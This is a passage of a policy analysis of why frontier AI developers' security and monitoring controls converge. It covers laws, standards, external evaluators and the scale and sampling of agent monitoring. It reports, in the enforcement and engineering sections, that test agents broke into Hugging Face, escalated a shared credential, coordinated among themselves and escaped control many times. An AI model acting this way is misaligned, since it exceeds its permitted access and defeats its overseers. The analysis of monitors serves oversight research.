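The controls in the first two rows work differently, so their appearance within two months of each other does not show that OpenAI copied Anthropic. Anthropic limited only the rate of outbound traffic, which would not stop someone from sending a small file to any destination. It called this control "more unique" to protecting weights than the rest of its programme, and its report on the safeguards lists the limits next to two-party authorisation. OpenAI's rule, as the technology site Futurism described it, restricted which connections could exist at all, but would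 not stop a slow leak to an approved destination.

The timing also suggests a cause other than Anthropic's announcement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's security drive sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, four months before that announcement. Futurism speculated that government pressure might be another motive, because OpenAI had signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in June. However, that contract could hardly have started a drive that was already under way in the winter.

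Anthropic's default block is the better candidate for copying, because it shares a mechanism with OpenAI's earlier rule. Anthropic's security drive began in April 2026, nine months after the press had described OpenAI's version, so Anthropic had time to read about it. But Anthropic didn't need OpenAI's example, because firewall administrators have used deny-by-default rules for decades, and a company that already limited how fast data could leave would naturally think next about where the data was going.

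The exceptions to the two outbound blocks might show whether one was copied from the other, but neither company has published which destinations it permits, who can add to the list, or how long an exception lasts. Public evidence does not show that either block derives from the other, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a case of imitation.

### People and organisations that carry controls between companies

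Safety controls may also spread when staff move between companies, but this is hard to measure. There seem to be no reliable public counts of the security engineers and framework authors who move between frontier developers, and counts of all engineers would be a poor guide to so small a group. The known cases hint that controls spread this way. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, as had Christiano before he founded the Alignment Research Center. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team that OpenAI's 2023 framework names as a source of safeguards, joined Anthropic in May 2024.

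Anthropic's founders left OpenAI well before either company had a framework, and Leike joined Anthropic after both had one. They therefore can't have carried the first framework from one company to the other, though they may well have carried later controls. Former colleagues may also share a sense of which risks matter, which DiMaggio and Powell would have called normative isomorphism.

The Frontier Model Forum is a more visible channel. Its report on frameworks covers its six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), all of which had a framework. The Forum found that every member covered at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. It called this an emerging consensus. It also runs or describes forums in which developers can voluntarily disclose problems to one another, and suggests that the companies'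 different ways of setting a risk baseline "may benefit from harmonized practices".

By describing the companies' consensus back to them, the Forum tends to strengthen it. Outsiders can see this happening in Google DeepMind's footnotes. The first version of its framework cites the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. Version 2.0 adds a Forum brief on the components of safety frameworks, and version 3.0 cites the Forum's technical reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the Forum, the American government and the European Commission among the bodies whose feedback the company may use when it assesses risks. However, the Forum's report leaves safeguards to separate papers, so it can explain shared headings and risk categories much better than shared logging rules.

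Direct contact between rivals has increased. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks by mid-September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, compared this to airlines and aircraft makers, which have shared safety lessons for decades. Competition law has been a concern, and a Senate proposal would give companies a limited antitrust exemption to share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Lehane said collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption first.

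Outside evaluators see inside several companies, so they are well placed to spread ideas among them, even if they never reveal a secret. METR has assessed agents at four developers. An evaluator that has found a weakness in one company's monitors knows what to try at the next. If two companies fix the same reported weakness, their monitors may become similar even though neither company has seen the other's.

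Suppliers can spread mistakes in the same way. Lahav, the RAND co-author, is now chief executive of Irregular, which tests AI models for security. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to another ITPro story that identifies Irregular as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies may build the next common source themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three were going ahead with a new standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The Information tags the story with the name "Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA)". The body was still a plan then, so it cannot explain the controls the companies already had.

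A standard agreed by three rivals could make later research much harder, because their controls would then match by agreement and nobody could work out from the controls alone what each company would have chosen independently. Researchers should therefore record the companies' controls in detail before the first standard appears. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, gives them a smaller opportunity to trace a common source. It proposes five new levels for protecting research know-how, based on 44 ways of stealing it. If frameworks start to use five levels for this purpose over the next year or two, the source will be plain.

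### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, in which Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. In November OpenAI named four evaluators.

The pledge is about as clear a case of imitation as public evidence can provide. Within days of a direct competitor acting, OpenAI promised to do the same and referred openly to what the competitor had done, so there is no need to compare arbitrary details for signs of copying. The White House accord on AI safety, which OpenAI later cited, can't have been the original reason for the pledge, because OpenAI signed the accord afterward.

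What OpenAI went on to do is a different matter. ITPro sets out what each evaluator will examine:

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the existing safeguards would catch them |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
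| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI said it would give evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. It also gave reasons unrelated to Anthropic. It cited years of earlier work with outside evaluators, including an investigation after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and wrote that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the White House accord. California sued OpenAI over its safety record the same week.

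OpenAI's phrase "also support" doesn't justify ITPro's conclusion that political pressure forced the company to act and that OpenAI admits this. A company writes "also support" when one project satisfies two obligations, and the phrase doesn't show which it considered first. The accord may have made the pledge harder to abandon, pushed OpenAI to name evaluators sooner, or changed nothing.

Imitation explains the promise but only part of the programme. OpenAI might have invited METR in after July anyway, perhaps a few months later and under another name. A draft agreement with METR from August would show that Altman had matched Amodei's promise with work already in progress, whereas a first email to METR sent the day after the pledge would suggest that OpenAI started the programme because of the promise.

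Two companies can both have "embedded" evaluators on completely different terms, so the terms matter more than the word. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed METR's review of its August risk report. Other terms worth comparing are whether OpenAI's evaluators can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, and what happens to a training run when METR reports a problem with it.

### Learning from a rival, or copying for appearance

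Copied controls are often better than those a company works out for itself. A security team that ignores a rival's tested design in favour of its own untested one takes a risk just to be original. METR wanted companies to borrow from one another. It expected developers to try out policies, let others criticise them, and solve many practical problems that the next company would then not have to solve.

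Google DeepMind argues that certain protections reduce the risk to society only if every relevant developer has similar ones, because a person who wants a dangerous answer will go to whichever model gives it. A company that matches its rivals for this reason is doing something useful rather than conforming for its own sake.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allows it to judge the security of its model weights adequate if it equals or exceeds the security that others apply to similar models. Such a rule gives a company a reason to improve when its rivals do, but also lets it justify not improving when they don't. In 2023 Anthropic deliberately ruled out part of this justification by measuring the risk from its models against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models. It explained that a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum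 calls the gradual loosening that Stelling and colleagues described "risk creep", and considers the choice of baseline unsettled.

Learning and copying for appearance should leave different traces inside a company. A team that is learning has a reason to test the borrowed control before relying on it, to drop the parts that don't suit its systems, and to keep records of both. A company copying for appearance would keep the parts that outsiders can see and spend little on the rest. Google DeepMind's top security level in 2024 called for confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it, on the company's own TPU chips. A company that was learning would adapt a general goal to its own hardware in this way.

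A company that runs a working control also learns things that its rivals' documents don't contain. Anthropic reported that its bandwidth limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. This is a plausible result of running a real control, but it is Anthropic's own account, so an auditor would want to see the maps of data flows.

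The best test of whether a company copied a safety control to learn from it or for appearance is how it responds when the control proves flawed. Suppose an evaluator shows that one company's monitor misses a certain kind of deception, and the finding reaches every company that uses a similar monitor. Companies that copied the design to learn from it should check and change their own monitors even if no customer or journalist ever hears about the flaw, while those that copied it for appearance have no reason to act until somebody asks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI called its own framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. An auditor could ask other companies with related frameworks for their internal discussions of that judgement and for whatever they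 changed as a result.

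## Laws, certificates and customer contracts

Banks, hospitals and software suppliers had to control access, keep logs and monitor their networks long before frontier models existed. Frontier developers faced the same demands when they began selling to businesses, before any legislature passed a frontier AI law.

### Requirements older than frontier AI

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, first published in 2005. The current version, from 2022, has an annex of 93 controls. These include restricting who may use information and systems, and keeping, protecting and analysing logs of activity and faults. The 2022 version added a control on monitoring networks and applications for anomalous behaviour. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing, but one that sells access to its models over the internet would struggle to justify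 keeping no logs.

SOC 2 is an American scheme in which an independent accountant reports on a company's controls. The criteria cover limiting access to authorised users and monitoring systems for anomalies. For a "Type 2" report, the accountant tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, which can reveal some gaps between written policy and practice that a comparison of documents misses.

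The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a more detailed catalogue, SP 800-53. Federal agencies must use it for their own systems, and cloud companies must implement a selection of its controls before they can sell to those agencies. The catalogue specifies what a log entry must contain: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. Each organisation decides how long to keep the entries.

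Two items in the NIST catalogue are relevant to controls whose origins were hard to trace from the companies' own documents. The first is to deny network traffic by default, outbound as well as inbound, and allow exceptions. NIST includes it in its standard sets for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, so a cloud service approved at those levels should already have some version of the outbound-traffic block. The second is to require two people to authorise a sensitive action. NIST puts this in none of its standard sets, so an organisation has to choose it deliberately. The similarity between two developers that both require a second person's approval therefore needs more explanation than if both block outbound traffic.

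Anthropic and OpenAI have ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 Type 2 reports for their business products. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have both for the cloud platforms through which they sell models. Business customers ask for these documents before signing a contract. A bank usually sends a new supplier a long security questionnaire, and a SOC 2 report covers much of it. Cyber insurers also ask about multifactor login and monitoring.

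All this makes the ordinary controls very common. ISO's survey counted more than 70,000 valid ISO 27001 certificates in 2022, and nearly every holder must have some form of access control, logging and monitoring. If we compare frontier developers with cloud software firms that have the same customers, we need no explanation specific to AI for why the developers have these controls.

But a certificate covers only the parts of the business that the company chose to include. A certificate for a chatbot sold to offices doesn't have to cover the research cluster where agents help train the next model. The three texts also predate the practice of using one model to review another's transcripts, and none specifies a sampling rate for it. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its catalogue to AI systems, including agents. If developers adopt the result, their agent controls will also have a common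 source.

The safety frameworks borrow much less from older standards. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five of them with general risk-management standards, chiefly ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart. The standards expect an organisation to define risk and judge it by severity and likelihood, whereas the frameworks often leave the definition implicit and rely on capability thresholds. Some frameworks also set up channels for reporting serious incidents, which the general standards don't explicitly address. Companies that had built their frameworks from ISO's text would probably have kept its vocabulary, so these differences fit the evidence that METR supplied the idea.

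### What the newer rules require

Rules written specifically for frontier AI are much less detailed than NIST's catalogue, with one European exception.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | From when | Access to weights | Audit logs and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed, voluntarily | May 2024, with frameworks due by February 2025 | Invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders | No detail |
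| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models; the Code binds only signatories | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Only authorised people and software, with regular reviews | Intrusion detection, alerts and a register of devices that hold weights |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 training operations and revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights | Describe how it manages risk from internal use |
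| New York's RAISE Act | The same size of developer | January 2027 | Security measures in the framework | No detail |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers and their outside evaluators | Enacted in 2026 | Security measures in the framework | Outside evaluation of compliance |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | September 2026 | Internal controls, unspecified | An outside auditor and a board committee |

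The Seoul commitments had the clearest effect on timing. Nine frameworks followed the first three. Naver's and Magic's appeared in the summer of 2024, and at least six more, from Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (a draft), appeared in February 2025, the month of the deadline. If nine companies had each picked a month at random between June 2024 and December 2025, the chance of six or more picking February 2025 would be less than two in a million.

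The companies had been able to read Anthropic's framework for well over a year, so imitation alone doesn't explain why so many published in the same month. They probably wrote a framework because they had promised one, and read the earlier ones to see what it should look like. There was no penalty for breaking the promise, and ten months after the deadline METR's list contained only ten of the sixteen original signatories, with IBM, Mistral and Samsung among those missing. Naver signed and published, but its framework is the only one of the twelve without a section on securing model weights, which the commitments had mentioned.

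The EU's AI Act requires, in broad terms, that providers of models with "systemic risk" evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives a more detailed way to meet these duties. Under its security appendix, only explicitly authorised people and software should have access to unreleased weights, with multifactor login and a review of access at least every six months. The appendix also includes sandboxing to reduce the risk that a model copies itself to outside systems. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. A draft from March 2025 set RAND's security level 3 as the minimum, while the final version names the kinds of attacker to defend against.

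The Code is therefore the only instrument in the table that could readily produce matching mechanisms. The final version came too late to be the origin of some of them. Anthropic announced its second-person approval two months before it, and OpenAI had begun its security drive by the previous winter. But drafts had circulated since November 2024, and both companies could comment on them. A company might have adopted a control because it expected the Code to require it, or the drafters might have included the control because a company already used it.

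SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework, and prohibits it from making materially false statements about its compliance. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the company decides most of what the framework contains. A company that required two approvals for access to model weights and one that required a single password could both satisfy the duty to describe their security.

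The American laws set deadlines for incident reports. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, California and Illinois typically allow 15 days, or 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent. New York allows 72 hours. Most of the instruments also specify how long developers must keep compliance documents, generally the life of the model plus five years, or ten years under the EU Act. These periods don't apply to audit logs, which record what people and agents did. The law would therefore be enough to explain why several developers reported incidents within 15 days, but if they all kept agent transcripts for the same odd number of days, there would have to be another explanation.

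### Laws that followed industry practice

CSIS compared nine instruments through June 2026: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency law that Anthropic had proposed to legislators. All nine call for a published safety framework, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them. Eight also include security measures such as protecting model weights. CSIS was surprised that Anthropic's proposal did not.

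The more demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and put duties on companies that rent out computing clusters. None of the newer bills has the shutdown requirement. An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed too high a risk, but the legislature removed that ban.

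CSIS thinks that governments and companies influenced one another while the same people moved between drafting efforts, a process it calls "coevolution". It doubts that the EU exported its rules to America. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and later chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped to lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The same few developers also gave their views in both the EU and America.

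Coevolution seems right as a description but is too broad as an explanation. The term would apply whether companies led governments, governments led companies, or both followed the same advisers.

The numbers in the bills are more informative, because legislators could have chosen others. The threshold of 10^26 training operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, and most of the state bills still use it. SB 53 added the $500 million revenue test and defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York and Massachusetts then adopted both the revenue test and the 50-death figure, and Illinois adopted the death figure. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's failed HB 286 had the same computing and revenue thresholds.

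Galton's problem therefore applies to the laws as well. Three state legislatures require a safety framework, but they did not independently conclude that frameworks work. CSIS suspects that the final text of California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with other bills quickly moving towards it. A developer that complies with California's law has already done much of what New York's requires.

### Edelman's theory and SB 53

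Lauren Edelman, whose 1990 study traced the spread of grievance procedures, later developed a theory of how organisations shape the laws that apply to them. She described the theory with Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999). In their account, the process begins with a law that contains a vague term, such as "discrimination". Personnel managers and lawyers devise a response, such as a grievance procedure, and tell employers that it will protect them in court. The procedure spreads until it seems to be what the law meant all along. Judges then start to mention it, treat it as relevant evidence, and eventually accept it as compliance without examining whether it works.

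American harassment law moved some way in this direction. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, both from 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence to certain claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the remedies offered. Personnel managers had been recommending complaint procedures as a protection well before the Court made them relevant to this defence.

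The dates and content of SB 53 fit the theory. Anthropic published its framework two years before Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and most of METR's twelve companies had one by then. The statute requires a "frontier AI framework", a kind of document these companies had already developed, and largely accepts the thresholds they set. The passage that METR quotes asks for the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

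Legislators added compulsory outside audits to California's AI safety bill in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. The remaining requirements were close to what the leading companies already did. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

But Edelman's process begins with a vague law that organisations interpret. Here, companies wrote their frameworks before any statute existed, in response to METR's proposal and requests from governments, and a legislature then wrote them into law without courts interpreting anything first. SB 53 is therefore evidence for only the second half of her theory. It also cannot have caused the first frameworks, although it gives companies a strong reason to keep them.

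The law can also absorb a practice without deferring to it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence while the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. Companies design the controls because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies check their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be. If the state accepts any document with the right headings, Edelman's prediction will have come true. If it asks detailed questions about who can approve access and then checks the answers, that would count against the prediction.

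### Who benefits from rules that match existing programmes

Over about five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a proposal for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on aviation regulation, that could block a model's release. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis preferred a standards body that industry would fund and the government would oversee. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release.

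Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. The three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for certification, while a startup or an open-source project would have to acquire them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against a "safety cartel" in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, thought it suspicious that American companies were asking for a slowdown just as cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights were taking business from them. Both accepted that the companies' worries about safety were also sincere.

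The companies reply that their proposals cover only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's proposal to legislators applied only to the largest developers. SB 53's revenue test also singles out large developers, and a startup with $20 million in sales falls far below the threshold.

That answers the charge fairly well for SB 53 but less well for the certification schemes. A body that controls access to the market could later extend its requirements to smaller companies, and an open-weight developer cannot recall a model that fails a new test.

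Anthropic left weight security out of its proposal, which also counts against the idea that it wanted to burden rivals with controls it had already paid for. Weight security is expensive and Anthropic had invested heavily in it, so requiring it by law would have been an obvious way to raise a competitor's costs. The omission better fits another kind of capture, in which companies try to keep the law from requiring anything they don't already do or might want to change. The changes to SB 53 and the RAISE Act are evidence for this second kind. If this explanation is correct, the resemblance between the laws and the companies' programmes is weak evidence of what the laws caused.

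### Enforcement up to December 2026

The laws' effect on practice should depend on how closely compliance is checked, and checking has only just begun. The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

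The break-in at Hugging Face in July had already made the office look badly informed. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored people's use of their models. The Commission had judged the companies' voluntary answers insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. It had found no breach and imposed no penalty at that stage. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the Act would apply once a model escaped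 from its test environment and affected the EU market. If a court rejected that reading, European law would put much less pressure on companies to monitor internal agents, where several of the year's failures occurred.

At the end of September, California served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of its investigation into the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

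The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. Under laws like these, a control that a company described voluntarily can become a promise it has to keep. That should reduce decoupling, the gap between what companies say and what they do, because a false description now carries legal risk. It may also make the documents vaguer and so more alike, since a lawyer who read the complaint would advise clients to promise less.

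OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. The company also pointed to its technical reports and stronger safeguards. If the case goes to trial, it will test Edelman's prediction about judges. If the court asked whether OpenAI had the usual kind of monitors, companies would have a legal reason to match their rivals' controls, because they could defend a control by showing that rivals had the same one. That incentive would disappear if the court instead asked whether the monitors would have caught the agents.

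### Developers under different rules

Comparing developers shows a state law's effect better than comparing states does, because the same few companies sell across the whole country. A company that changes its weight security for California has also changed it for Utah, where a similar bill failed.

Size is one possible way to group companies. CSIS used public estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 put only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. By those estimates, SB 53 would not apply to Anthropic, but Anthropic published a framework for complying with the law in December 2025, so it evidently expected to be covered. Because developers rarely disclose how much computing they use, an outsider relying on public estimates would put some companies in the wrong group.

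Cohere is a more reliable example of a smaller developer. Its framework covers the fewest of METR's elements, yet it goes into detail on ordinary controls such as just-in-time access. This roughly fits a company whose business customers send it security questionnaires. Cohere had signed the Seoul commitments, which explains why it published a framework, but those commitments don't mention just-in-time access. Customer demand and ordinary security practice better explain these details, though a single company can't show which mattered more.

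Researchers could compare Meta with its rivals within the EU, because Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice in 2025, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta still has to meet the AI Act's broader duties, so researchers could check whether it reviews access to unreleased weights every six months, as the Code specifies. If it does, the Code can't be the only reason its rivals do. Nobody has published the answer, and Meta differs from its rivals in other ways. For example, it has released the weights of many models, which no longer need protection from theft.

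China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to monitor their networks and keep the logs for at least six months. A developer in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco may therefore both have logs and monitoring, but under different rules. So neither SB 53 nor the EU Code is likely to account for the ordinary controls, though legal pressure within each country still could.

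The comparison is weaker for the newer controls. Many Chinese companies release their models' weights, so protecting the weights matters mainly before release. Their engineers read American papers and frameworks, and some of the companies sell abroad. Tom's Hardware reported in November, citing Reuters, that ByteDance had set up an "Alignment & Preparedness" team. "Preparedness" is OpenAI's term for this work, and neither American nor European law requires a team with that name. Imitation is a reasonable guess, but the name isn't evidence of how ByteDance monitors its agents.

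### What happened when pressure eased

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The order had required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights. Six companies published frameworks the following month, Anthropic announced new limits on outbound data in May, and the press reported OpenAI's stricter network rules in July. This suggests that the order was not the main reason for those protections, since companies should otherwise have started to relax them.

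This is weaker evidence than it looks that the controls didn't depend on the order, because other pressures were increasing at the same time. The Seoul deadline fell within weeks of the revocation, the EU's duties began in August, and DeepSeek's success had made American companies more afraid of theft. The order had also required reports about security rather than any particular control, so revoking it mostly removed paperwork. The state laws kept its 10^26 threshold.

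In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a commitment to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. No law required the original pledge, and competition made it harder to keep. Two months later, Anthropic began its drive to strengthen the security of its model weights. Because it strengthened security even after dropping the other commitment, it probably believes it needs the security.

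The two events aren't fully comparable, because a pause threatens revenue in a way that an access rule doesn't. The timing also allows a legal explanation. SB 53 had required large developers to comply with their published frameworks since 1 January, so leaving an ambitious promise in a framework had just become riskier. Anthropic's separate compliance document makes this less likely to have been the main reason, but ruling it out would require minutes of the decision.

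Congress may soon provide a cleaner test of the law's influence. As introduced in the House in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed that state laws more protective than the bill should survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). She may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, and Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). At a debate on 1 December, the head of a technology trade group still argued for one national standard (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

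Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside evaluations. Under the original bill, that requirement could lapse while the technical risks stayed the same, and researchers could see which developers kept paying evaluators. They would have to exclude companies that had promised outside audits under the White House accord. Under Trahan's version, the Illinois requirement would probably remain, so researchers could not make this comparison.

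## What the engineering problem requires, and what the 2026 incidents changed

Frontier developers would probably keep much of their logging, access rules and monitoring even if no law or contract required them. A company that runs agents on its own systems sometimes has to find out what one of them did. It also has to expect that someone will eventually steal an account, and its agents produce more text than its staff can read. These facts rule out some ways of working, but companies still have more choices than the similar headings in their documents suggest.

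### What the problem forces

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The two companies first investigated separately. On 20 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. These matches showed the companies that they were probably investigating the same incident. Neither could have made that connection without records from both.

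Any company that wants to reconstruct an incident needs an audit log, whatever its rivals or regulators think, but nothing forces it to read the log promptly. The agents left their first message for one another on an OpenAI server on 12 May, ten weeks before anyone connected them with Hugging Face.

The argument about access concerns standing access, which is permission that is always on. If 200 employees have standing access to the model weights, a thief who takes over any one of their accounts can reach the weights at any hour. If each employee instead gets access for two hours a week, a stolen account can't reach the weights about 99% of the time, unless the thief can also get a new request approved.

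Sharing one credential among many users makes a theft worse. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same credential for Artifactory, an internal service from which they fetched software packages. When agents found a flaw that let them use this credential to gain administrator access, every other agent that held it could do the same. OpenAI removed the credential from new research workloads in early July. This reasoning supports having fewer accounts, with less access, for less time, but it does not require a second approver, a one-hour session or a hardware key.

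Volume is the deciding factor in monitoring. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents had analysed tens of millions of sessions in the five months to March 2026. If a person could check each session in five minutes, which is optimistic for an agent that may have worked for hours, reviewing only ten million would take about 833,000 hours. Someone who reads for 40 hours a week reads for about 867 hours in five months, so the company would need about 960 full-time reviewers. At thirty million sessions, it would need nearly 2,900.

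The reviewing model raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. If each alert took an hour to examine, one full-time employee could almost keep up. The saving is real only if the monitor catches what matters, and the number of alerts doesn't measure how much it missed.

A company could also avoid the problem by using fewer agents, or by having people read a small sample and accepting that they will miss the rest. Volume therefore makes automated review necessary only if a company chooses to use agents on this scale and wants to find individual cases of misbehaviour. Frontier developers have mostly chosen this scale for commercial reasons, which is one way competition can produce similar controls without copying.

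### Choices that stay open

Even then, the company has to decide how much to review, and when. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology site, compared the monitoring systems that the large developers had described by the end of October. It reports that Anthropic reviewed 0.2% of one part of its internal traffic, and that this part included the transcripts of its July cybersecurity incidents.

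If the company reviews 0.2% of transcripts, the same misbehaviour would have to appear in about 1,500 transcripts before the company had a 95% chance of sampling it at least once. At 5%, about 60 would be enough. Reviewing every transcript solves this but uses computing power that the company could have used for training.

Live review can stop an action before it does harm, but it slows the agent down, and false alarms interrupt legitimate work. A monitor that reads the session afterwards has more evidence, because the full record shows what a harmless-looking first step led to.

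Companies also have to choose which model does the reviewing. A stronger model should detect more. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those built on two smaller related models, though part of the difference arose because OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol. But a monitor closely related to the model it reviews may share that model's faults, and a weaker, older model may be easier to trust.

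Finally, somebody has to receive the alerts. If a monitor wrongly flags one session in a thousand, ten million sessions in five months would produce 10,000 false alarms, or about one every 22 minutes, day and night. People would soon stop responding to them. A company can tolerate more missed cases, hire more responders, or limit urgent alerts to the most dangerous work, and engineering alone doesn't determine which it chooses.

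OpenAI and Anthropic have made different choices, and both have changed them. Anthropic's February risk report lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, and a separate review of proposed code changes. The company added the sampling rates in April. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes OpenAI's March system, which read its internal coding agents' tool use and reasoning and passed suspicious cases to people.

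| Choice | OpenAI, March 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 | Anthropic, February to April 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When review happens | After a session ends | At the end of each agent turn in frontier training and internal coding, without holding up the action | After the event | After the event, with sandboxes or classifiers alongside for the most autonomous uses |
| How much | Standard internal coding deployments | Every training run by reinforcement learning, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | From all output of common agent software down to 0.02% of other traffic | Most high-risk internal use; some traffic at 0.2% |
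| What reviews it | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Probes, a reviewer model, an investigating agent and, for sensitive work, network records | Claude Opus 4.6 | Models weaker than those they watch |
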